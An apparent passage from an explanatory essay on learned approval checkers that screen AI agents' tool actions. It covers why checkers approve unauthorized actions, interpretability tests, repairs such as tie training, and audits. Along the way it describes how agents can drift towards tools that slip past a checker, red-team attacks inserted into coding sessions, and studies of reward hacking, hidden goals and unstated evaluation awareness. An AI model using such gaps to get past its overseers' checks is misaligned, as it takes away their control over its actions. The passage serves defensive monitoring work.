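Without the scope statements, the checker rated only 10 of the actions as poorly authorized. With them, it gave that rating to 76, so its ratings usually reflected the rule. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 high-risk actions but approved 16 of the 30 medium-risk ones. Those 16 approvals account for most of the 22 misses in that run.

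Yang and colleagues searched the rationales given for the 16 approvals and found that 15 mentioned reversibility, limited scope or small scale. Apparently, the checker had identified these actions as unauthorized by the user but approved them because they could do little damage.

That is a different fault from relying on a spurious feature. Reversibility affects the stakes, so a cautious employee could reasonably take it into account. But some employees would refuse any change to a colleague's file, even one that IT could undo the next morning. More training examples about tool names would not settle whether low risk can make up for missing permission. Somebody has to decide that and write it into the policy.

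### Whether to believe the stated reasons

The rationales fit the decisions well, since the checker blocked every poorly authorized action that it rated high-risk and approved about half of those it rated medium-risk. But the same model produced the ratings, the rationale and the decision, so something else could have caused the decision and the model could then have written a rationale to match. A word search shows only that a rationale mentions reversibility, and the rationale for a blocked action may mention it too.

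The developer could search for the same words in the rationales for the 14 medium-risk actions that the checker blocked. If the words are just as common there, they don't explain the approvals. The developer could also resubmit the 16 approved actions with a note saying that the change is permanent. If the checker now blocks most of them, reversibility did affect its decisions.

Developers can find out why a test failed only if they save the checker's rationales. In the first Codex run with scope statements, the checker approved 17 out-of-scope actions. Complete rationales were missing for 10 of them, so Yang and colleagues could not determine why the checker had approved those 10.

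In an experiment published in August 2026, Mishra and colleagues showed how far a model's reasoning and its choice can diverge. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on four-option school mathematics questions where the correct answer was always option A. They rewarded the models for the right choice and the right format, but not for their reasoning. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions.

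Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A about 99% of the time and scored about 26%, no better than guessing. A copy trained with the answers in random positions scored about 67%. The first copy could still do some arithmetic, as could the larger Qwen2.5-3B. On a question about how much more one box of juice cost than another, the 3B model correctly worked out $2, which was option D, but answered A.

To count such cases, Mishra and colleagues had another language model judge whether the written reasoning supported the correct answer. Qwen2.5-3B reasoned correctly but chose the wrong answer on 66% of the questions, compared with 6% for a copy trained on shuffled answers. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, gave 19% and 0%. The two methods gave different estimates of how common the problem was, but both showed a large difference between the models.

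The reasoning contained good arithmetic and no sign that the position of the options mattered, but moving the options revealed that it did. In a separate test, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it honestly. After training on the questions where A was always correct, the model chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when that was option A, and never when it was option B. The original model chose killing at most 4% of the time. Further training on shuffled answers reduced the 84% only to 70%.

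An approval model could fail in the same way. It might correctly write that the draft belongs to a colleague and then approve the deletion because the request uses the file tool. The mismatch between the stated reason and the decision would be a useful warning, because that reason could not have produced the decision.

But this was a small experiment with an extreme cue that was right in every training example. The larger Qwen2.5 models were also much less affected. By the judge's count, the mismatch occurred on 10% of questions for the 7-billion-parameter model and 5% for the 14-billion-parameter one. However, Llama 3.1-8B, the largest Llama model in the experiment, chose A 94% of the time and had a mismatch rate of 29%, higher than those of the smaller Llama models. No one has reported that Codex's checker, whose reasons and decisions agreed, went through this kind of training.

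Written reasons may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey gives this as one reason to examine models' internal activity directly.

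### Evidence from inside the model

A neural network turns a request into a decision through a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations. Developers who run the model on their own computers can record them, but those who rent a commercial model usually can't and have to rely on the tests above.

A logistic regression needs no special tools, because its weights show exactly how it decides. For neural networks, researchers have several methods.

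**Input sensitivity maps** show how much a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Tien and colleagues drew such maps for their robots' learned rewards. For an approval model, a map that highlighted the tool name but not the owner would suggest that the model relied on the wrong feature.

The maps can mislead when a model is very confident. In a logistic regression with one input, the sensitivity of the approval probability p is p(1 − p)w, where w is the weight. Two models that both decide entirely by tool name can look very different:

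| Constant | Weight on file tool | Approval, file tool | Approval, shell | Sensitivity at file tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 88% | 12% | 0.42 |
| −6 | 12 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.03 |

The second model depends on the tool name even more, but its sensitivity is only a fourteenth as large, because a slight change barely moves a probability that is already close to 100%. Measuring the sensitivity of the score before it is converted to a probability avoids this particular problem, as does switching the tool completely in a matched pair.

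**Probes** are small classifiers that predict a property of a request from the model's activations, and they could help to identify a missing fact. If a probe can predict whether a file belongs to the employee or a colleague, that information has reached the model, and the developer should look for another cause of the failure. If the probe fails, the model may not represent the file's owner, or the probe may be too simple to detect it.

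A probe cannot show that the model uses what the probe finds. The tool name is in every request, so a probe will almost certainly detect it, even in a model that ignores it. A probe can also learn a shortcut. One trained on the 200 office records to detect high stakes could score 98% just by detecting the tool name, so the probe needs conflict cases as much as the approval model does.

Some probes seem to work at scale. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model reward hacks, meaning that it earns its reward by cheating at the task. Goodfire, which specializes in studying the inside of neural networks, built probes that detect this signal as the model runs. A model that relies on a tool's name may produce no comparable signal, because it need not represent anything as wrong.

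A **sparse autoencoder** is a separate network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents. A feature that responded to the file tool and was active in most wrongful approvals would be a plausible cause of them. The developer could switch it off and see whether the decisions changed, which would be stronger evidence of cause than the feature's activity alone.

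Unlike a probe, this method does not require the developer to guess the cue beforehand. That helped in a 2025 exercise in which teams searched a model for a goal it had been trained to hide. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights, March '25*, a later comparison of eight techniques found that analysing the training data and sparse-autoencoder features worked best. Keyword search worked only for someone who knew what to look for. The team that could only send the model ordinary requests never found the goal, but it had no specific hypothesis to test. A developer who already suspects the tool name can test it without access to the model's internals.

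*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that describes a model's activations in ordinary language. One language model is trained to write the descriptions, and another to reconstruct the activations from them. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not mention it. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods, such as varying the prompt and observing the model's behavior.

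### How reliable internal evidence is

All of these methods can produce convincing explanations that are meaningless. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sensitivity maps, probes and sparse autoencoders can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights that have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for chance.

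Researchers recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. The office developer could train a second approval model on the same records with the employee's answers shuffled, then apply the same method to both models. If the "file tool" feature looks just as important in the second model, its apparent importance doesn't explain the first model's behavior.

Researchers disagree about which methods deserve more work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on practical problems with measurable results. The team had also published negative results on using sparse autoencoders for practical tasks. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, is more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that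 most individual neurons are understandable as they are, so researchers can study them directly and don't need a second network to untangle them.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had changed course in a similar way over the past year. It now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, including investigations of why models misbehaved. Investigators often need to know which circumstances drove a model's decision, just as the office developer needs to know whether the tool name did. To monitor its models, Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

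*Technical primer* (2026), published the same month by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), is similarly cautious. It says many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

None of this work examined a model that predicts one user's approvals. For now, a developer who finds an internal feature that seems to represent the file tool still needs to test it by submitting the same deletion through the shell.

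## Repairing the model and checking it in use

Once the developer knows why the model failed, they can choose a remedy that fits the cause, though each remedy has a drawback.

| Cause | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Learned cue | Remove the cue from the input | Loses any real preference about it |
| Learned cue | Ask the user about conflict cases | Takes up the user's attention |
| Learned cue | Train on matched pairs | People must check the pairs, which may contain a new cue |
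| Missing fact | Supply the fact with each request | Software must collect it reliably |
| Missing rule | Add a scope statement | The user may leave something out |

### Removing the cue

If the model has learned to rely on the tool name, the easiest remedy is to delete the name from its input and retrain. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly helped one of the robots described earlier.

Anthropic tested a similar change on its permission checker, which works from a prompt rather than a user's past approvals. The checker did worse on a set of overeager actions when its input included the agent's messages and tool results, so Anthropic leaves both out. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's own account more influence. A version that also left out the user's messages missed even fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked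 for. Without the tool results, the checker also can't tell whether the agent looked up a job's ID number or made it up.

In the office, deleting the tool name might not remove the cue. A shell request still contains a command such as `rm`, which identifies the tool just as well. The developer would have to replace each command with a standard description, such as "delete one file", and some descriptions would be wrong.

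Removing the cue also discards any real preference about it. If the employee refuses all shell commands on principle, a model that doesn't take the tool as an input will approve some of them. The developer can preserve this preference as a written rule that applies before the model runs, such as "always ask before using the shell". Unlike a learned weight, a written rule is easy to read and to withdraw. Claude Code has a comparable feature called hard denies, categories of action that the checker is designed never to approve, and users can add their own.

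### Asking about conflict cases

If the developer doesn't know whether the tool name is a real reason, the employee can settle the matter, but only if the question is well chosen. Suppose two of the earlier models are equally likely to be right. One puts all its weight on the stakes and the other puts all its weight on the tool name. Both predict an 88% chance that the employee will approve changing a draft with the file tool, so the answer would not help to choose between them. For deleting a contract with the file tool, they predict 12% and 88%. If the employee rejects that request, the probability that the stakes model is right rises from 50% to 88%. A second rejection of the same kind raises it to

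0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) = 0.98, or 98%.

Information gain measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty, on average. A gain of 1 bit would settle the choice. Asking about the draft gains 0 bits, and asking about the contract gains about 0.47 bits. The contract question is useful because the two models disagree about it, even though each is confident.

Chen and colleagues built a method on this idea in 2024 to reduce reward confusion. It learns from a fixed collection of recorded attempts at a task and proceeds as follows:

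1. Train a neural network that keeps a range of plausible weights, and draw ten versions of the reward from it.
2. For each unranked attempt, predict where each version would place it in a ranking from best to worst.
3. Choose the attempt whose true position would reveal most about the weights.
4. Ask a person to compare it with attempts already in the ranking until its position is clear.
5. Infer how it compares with everything else in the ranking, and retrain.

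Ranking the attempts reduces the number of questions needed. If 15 attempts are already in order, four comparisons are enough to place another, and its position then shows how it compares with all 15. But one wrong answer can lead to many wrong inferences, and Chen and colleagues warn that the method may be sensitive to noisy answers.

Every method could ask 300 questions on four of the six test tasks. In one of these, where the agent had to cross a row of lava, the new method earned an average return of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard preference learning. In a separate experiment with 25 runs of each method, the new method failed twice and the standard method six times. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The standard method needed 1,500 comparisons, five times as many questions, to become as consistent.

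Choosing informative questions may not have been enough by itself. A version that chose them without building a ranking failed in 6 of 25 runs, as often as the standard method. Approvals and rejections don't form a detailed ranking, so an office version would lose much of the benefit. The method also chooses only from existing recordings, and the first month's records include no cases where the file tool was used to delete a contract.

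A later method creates new situations to ask about. *CRED* (2026) samples several candidate rewards, keeps a varied subset, and trains an agent on each to see how it would behave. It then asks the person to compare the behaviours that would be most informative. An earlier version, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), also altered the environment. In simulated grids and street maps, it needed fewer rounds of questions than previous methods and generalized better to new environments. Training an agent for every candidate can take a long time. The office developer can avoid this by writing a request to delete a contract with the file tool.

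Any method that relies on disagreement among candidate models fails if they have all learned the same cue. The developer should therefore write some conflict cases by hand.

A system can also ask people to explain their choices. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a choice between two responses does not reveal the reason for it, and they recommend collecting reasons as well as actively selecting questions. Hwang and colleagues tested the use of reasons in experiments where the larger cube was the correct choice, but colour gave the same answer during training. Their method uses a language model to turn a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a direction in the reward model's internal representation. It then splits the representation of each attempt into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training makes the first part account for the choice and keeps the remainder equal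 for both attempts.

After the researchers swapped the colours, the new method was 82% accurate on the picking task, compared with 60% for a model trained on the same two tasks without reasons and 62% for a simpler way of using the reasons. The new method still scored 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. A program supplied these reasons and they were always correct, whereas an employee might give a vague or mistaken one. A short optional box under the "reject" button would be an easy way to collect employees' reasons.

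Asking more questions can tire users, and fatigue seemed to make Anthropic's testers less careful in long sessions. The assistant should therefore ask conflict questions instead of routine ones, and ask them early in a session. Dropping a question about an ordinary draft loses almost no information, because the answer would not have distinguished the two models.

### Training on matched pairs

Matched pairs can train a model as well as test it. Training on them teaches the model to change its answer when only the stakes differ and to keep the same answer when only the tool differs.

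*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, describes a large-scale example of training on pairs that change the meaning. HaloGuard screens users' requests to language models for harmful intent. A classifier that learned to block every mention of malware would also block people who defend against it. To avoid this, the developers divided harmful requests into narrow subcategories and paired each with a harmless one that kept the topic and much of the vocabulary but changed the purpose. For example, questions about arson are paired with questions about investigating fires. They also applied the same disguises, such as role-play or computer code, to both sides, so that a disguise would not indicate harm.

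Across seven tests, the smaller HaloGuard model had an average F1 score of 90.9 out of 100. F1 penalizes both missed harm and false alarms. The best competing open model scored 87.0 and was about nine times larger. HaloGuard's miss rate was 9.5% and its false-block rate was 4.3%. The developers reviewed 1,420 errors under their own policy and attributed about half to wrong labels in the tests, so the true miss rate may be lower. They did not report results for a version trained without the pairs, so we don't know how much the pairs contributed. HaloGuard judges requests rather than tool calls, and it learned from a written policy rather than from one user's answers.

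The project also shows how a repair can create a new cue. The developers first translated only the harmful requests into other languages. The model then learned to treat non-Latin writing as dangerous, and it blocked the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with high confidence. Translating the harmless counterparts too reduced the problem but did not remove it. In a multilingual test, the smaller model blocked 68.5% of harmless requests in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages, compared with 22.1% in English.

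Who wrote each response can also become a cue. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studied training data in which one language model wrote all the preferred responses and another wrote all the rejected ones. The training statistics suggested that the learner was using traces of the two writers. In the office, the same person or program should write both responses in each pair.

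#### Teaching the model to ignore the tool

Moya and colleagues proposed tie training, which uses pairs that differ only in a spurious feature. An office tie would be the same draft deletion with the file tool and with the shell. The training data present the pair as a comparison, and a coin toss decides which version counts as preferred. If m is the difference between the model's scores for the two versions, the average penalty is

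−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)], where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m).

This is smallest when m is 0, so training pushes the two scores together.

The earlier equations for the 200 office records show the effect. When the model could judge the stakes correctly only 90% of the time, its weights were about 0.31 on the stakes and 1.69 on the tool name. Under the same approximation, each tie adds 4/200 to the number multiplying w₂ in the second equation, so 50 ties change the equations to

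w₁ + 0.768w₂ = 1.6
0.768w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.92.

The weights become about 1.22 on the stakes and 0.49 on the tool name. For a contract deletion with the file tool, the predicted chance of approval falls from 80% to 32% if the model judges the stakes correctly.

But it misjudges the stakes 10% of the time, and the tool name had been compensating for that. The table shows the expected errors on 200 requests if the assistant acts whenever approval is more likely than not. The third column shows the errors after the update that lets the file tool handle half of the contract requests.

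| Model | Contract requests wrongly approved, current habits | Contract requests wrongly approved, after the update | Draft requests wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the tool name | 2 of 48 | 24 of 48 | 2 of 152 |
| After 50 ties, stakes 90% accurate | 4.8 of 48 | 4.8 of 48 | 15.2 of 152 |
| Receives the stakes exactly | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 152 |

Tie training makes the model safer after the update but worse before it. Giving the model the owner and backup status avoids this trade-off, so the developer should do that first, then use tie training to reduce any remaining reliance on the tool.

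Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both versions the same score, so Moya and colleagues rank candidate ties by the difference between the scores and train on those with the largest. In one experiment, a small language model recommended hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined the right choice, while seven other details, such as the building's age, predicted it only during training. After the researchers reversed those correlations, a model trained with the 500 top-ranked ties was 92.1% accurate, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. In a similar task where the misleading cue was the number of emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

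The researchers could make these ties exact because they controlled the data. They leave open how to make reliable ties from natural records and how many to use. The method also can't improve on the judgment used to call two items equal, a limit acknowledged in the discussion under *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*. If the employee has a good reason to distrust the shell, these pairs aren't ties, and training on them as ties would teach the model to ignore that reason.

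*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) replaces the coin toss with a deliberate bias. In the office, the shell version would always count as preferred, with a weight chosen to cancel the advantage the records give the file tool. Coin tosses leave that advantage in the original records, but they are safer if the developer has misjudged its size. Cancelling the advantage also leaves the tool name correlated with the stakes.

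### Concentrating on the requests that expose the error

A developer can also focus training on conflict cases without first identifying the cue. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does this using regret, the gap between the best possible score in a situation and the score the agent gets.

In one game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. An agent that always runs to that corner has no regret when the cheese is there, but high regret when it is elsewhere. An adversary, a program that selects the training mazes, looks for those with the highest regret, so it shows the agent more mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. The agent trains to minimize its worst-case regret.

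Ordinary training optimizes the average score instead. The tool-name rule is wrong on only 2% of the office records, so training that stops within two percentage points of a perfect score could end with that rule, even though it is wrong on every conflict case. The researchers proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum is also within that margin of the best possible average score, whatever mix of situations it meets later. This guarantee applies to agents that can see everything relevant, in situations the adversary can select.

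The researchers compared ordinary training with several approximations of the ideal method. Ordinary training needed the goal and the cue to conflict in about 10% of levels in two of the three games, and in about 1% in the third. In Langosco and colleagues' coin game, 2% was enough, so no fixed share of conflict cases is safe. In the cheese game, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of the levels had displaced cheese.

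They failed when such levels were too rare for the adversary to find. One version could succeed even when the original levels included none, but only if it could create them by editing other levels. In a more complex game with keys and chests, ordinary training did better than one regret-based method. That method estimated the best possible score from the agent's best past attempt, and the agent had rarely done well by chance on the levels that mattered.

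The researchers also assume that the reward is correct where the goal and its proxy conflict, though they note that real rewards may be wrong there. In the office, the reward is the employee's answer. Suppose the employee carelessly approved one of the two requests to delete a contract with the file tool. If training repeated those two records until they made up a quarter of the examples, an eighth of all examples would teach the model to approve such deletions. The developer should ask the employee to confirm answers on conflict cases before giving them extra weight.

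### Supplying missing facts and rules

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the checker might allow risky actions if it lacked context about the user's environment. In 2026 Anthropic began supplying some of that context. Before a `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository, the checker now finds out whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The same command can be routine or can leak a company's code, depending on the destination.

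The checker now also receives the state of the repository before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which discards any changes the user has not yet committed to the project's history. The command may be harmless if there are no such changes, but otherwise it could destroy a day's work. Anthropic also added rules about where secrets and confidential data may go.

Anthropic made these changes after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of those that got through. Apollo then retested the checker on a separate set that Anthropic never saw. The checker caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

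The private set makes it less likely that Anthropic had only patched the examples it was shown. But the company changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the result how much each new fact or rule contributed. Anthropic also doesn't give a false-block rate for the retest, and the attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes. Still, the improvement fits the earlier evidence that scope statements and reports of observed effects can greatly reduce errors.

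For the office assistant, software could look up each file's owner and backup status and add them to the request. This information should come from the filing system, not from the agent's account or a list the agent can edit. If the lookup fails, the assistant should ask the employee, because a blank field doesn't mean a file has no other owner. Scope statements also need maintenance, because one that allows changes to "the test environment" becomes dangerous if IT stops restoring that environment every night.

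### Checking a random sample of automatic approvals

Once the model is in use, the employee no longer sees most of the actions it approves. Unlike a wrongful block, a wrongful approval doesn't prompt a question, so it may go unnoticed until someone needs the missing file. The developer should therefore choose some automatic approvals at random and ask the employee whether each was right.

Suppose the model approves 5,000 actions in a month, and the employee carefully reviews 100 of them and objects to none. With about 95% confidence, this rules out only error rates above roughly 3%, so about 150 of the approvals could still be wrong. A larger sample with no objections would give a lower limit.

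| Approvals reviewed, with no objections | Wrongful approvals still possible among 5,000 |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 150 |
| 300 | About 50 |
| 1,000 | About 13 |

These limits assume that the employee recognizes every wrongful approval. If the employee catches only half of them, 100 reviews without an objection are consistent with up to about 300 wrongful approvals. If the employee catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the limit rises to about 1,100. A few careful reviews are therefore more useful than many hurried ones. The questions should not reveal that the model approved the action.

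A random sample contains few of the actions that matter most. If 200 of the 5,000 approvals affected the shared drive, a sample of 100 would include about four. The developer could have the employee check all 200 and a smaller random sample of the rest. The random sample is still needed because the software may have mislabelled some high-stakes actions as harmless.

### Keeping private test pairs

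Random reviews cover only what the assistant has already done, so the developer also needs a private set of matched pairs to test what it might do next. These pairs must stay out of the training data, the prompt and any discussion of how to fix the model.

Both halves of a pair must be in the same set, either training or test. If one half were in the training data, the model might do well on the other by recognizing the topic. *HaloGuard 1.0* keeps each original request together with its mirror, rewordings and translations. Once the developer has used a failed pair to repair the model, that pair is no longer an independent test, and the developer should write a new pair with a different file and task.

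The set of pairs should cover more than the cue that caused the last failure. Once the tool name is gone, the model might rely on the folder path, the time or the phrase "clean up". The developer should compare results pair by pair as well as in total, since Apollo's retest found new misses even though the overall miss rate had fallen.

A new tool, a new model or a change to the prompt is a reason to run the whole set again. If the office adds a tool for synchronizing folders, the model has no approvals or rejections for it and may treat it like an old tool with a similar name. The developer should write pairs that compare the new tool with each old one. Results can also go out of date quickly. When Anthropic published a comparison of its coding agent and Codex in August 2026, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Codex's checker the week before, which could change the results.

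### Why agents drift towards whatever gets approved

The approval model can become less reliable without changing, because the agent changes. Suppose the developer trains each new version of the assistant on the actions that the approval model approved. The model in the earlier matched-pair example approves 64% of contract deletions made with the file tool and 8% of those made with the shell, although the employee would reject all of them.

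At first, the assistant uses the file tool for 5% of the contract deletions it attempts. Approved file-tool deletions are eight times as likely to enter the next round of training as shell deletions, so the ratio of file-tool to shell attempts grows eightfold each round. The table assumes that each new version copies the mix of tools in its training examples.

| Training rounds | Contract deletions attempted with the file tool | Contract deletions approved |
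|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 11% |
| 1 | 30% | 25% |
| 2 | 77% | 51% |
| 3 | 96% | 62% |

Training reinforces whatever the approval model approves, even if the assistant doesn't understand that model or try to deceive it. The same thing would happen with wording if the model approved "tidy the folder" more often than "delete the files". It can also happen without training if the developer tries several versions of the assistant and keeps the one with the fewest blocked requests.

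Hwang and colleagues use the term "Causal Goodhart" for cases where optimizing a learned reward makes behaviour worse because the reward relies on features that accompany good behaviour without causing it. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) similarly argues that when a language model is trained directly on preferences, a spurious feature gains weight over successive training steps if it is more strongly associated with the preferred responses. The paper is about recommendations, not permissions, but the selection pressure is similar.

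A milder form of selection can occur within a single session. When Claude Code's checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may try something else. Anthropic instructs the agent to look for a safer method and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and turns to the user. This limits the number of attempts, but it won't help if the agent gets past the checker the first time it switches tools.

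Drift can also damage the approval model if the developer later retrains it on its own decisions. Each contract deletion it wrongly approved would then look like another example of the employee approving the file tool. The logs should therefore record automatic approvals separately from the employee's answers, and only the employee's answers should count as approval records.

The safest course is to avoid training or selecting the agent on the approval model's verdicts. If the developer does so, the employee should review a sample of the approved actions before they become training examples, paying extra attention to high-stakes ones. The developer should also give each new version of the agent the same set of tasks and record which tools and wording it uses. The approval rate is a poor guide, since in the table it rises from 11% to 62% even though the employee would have rejected all of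 those deletions.
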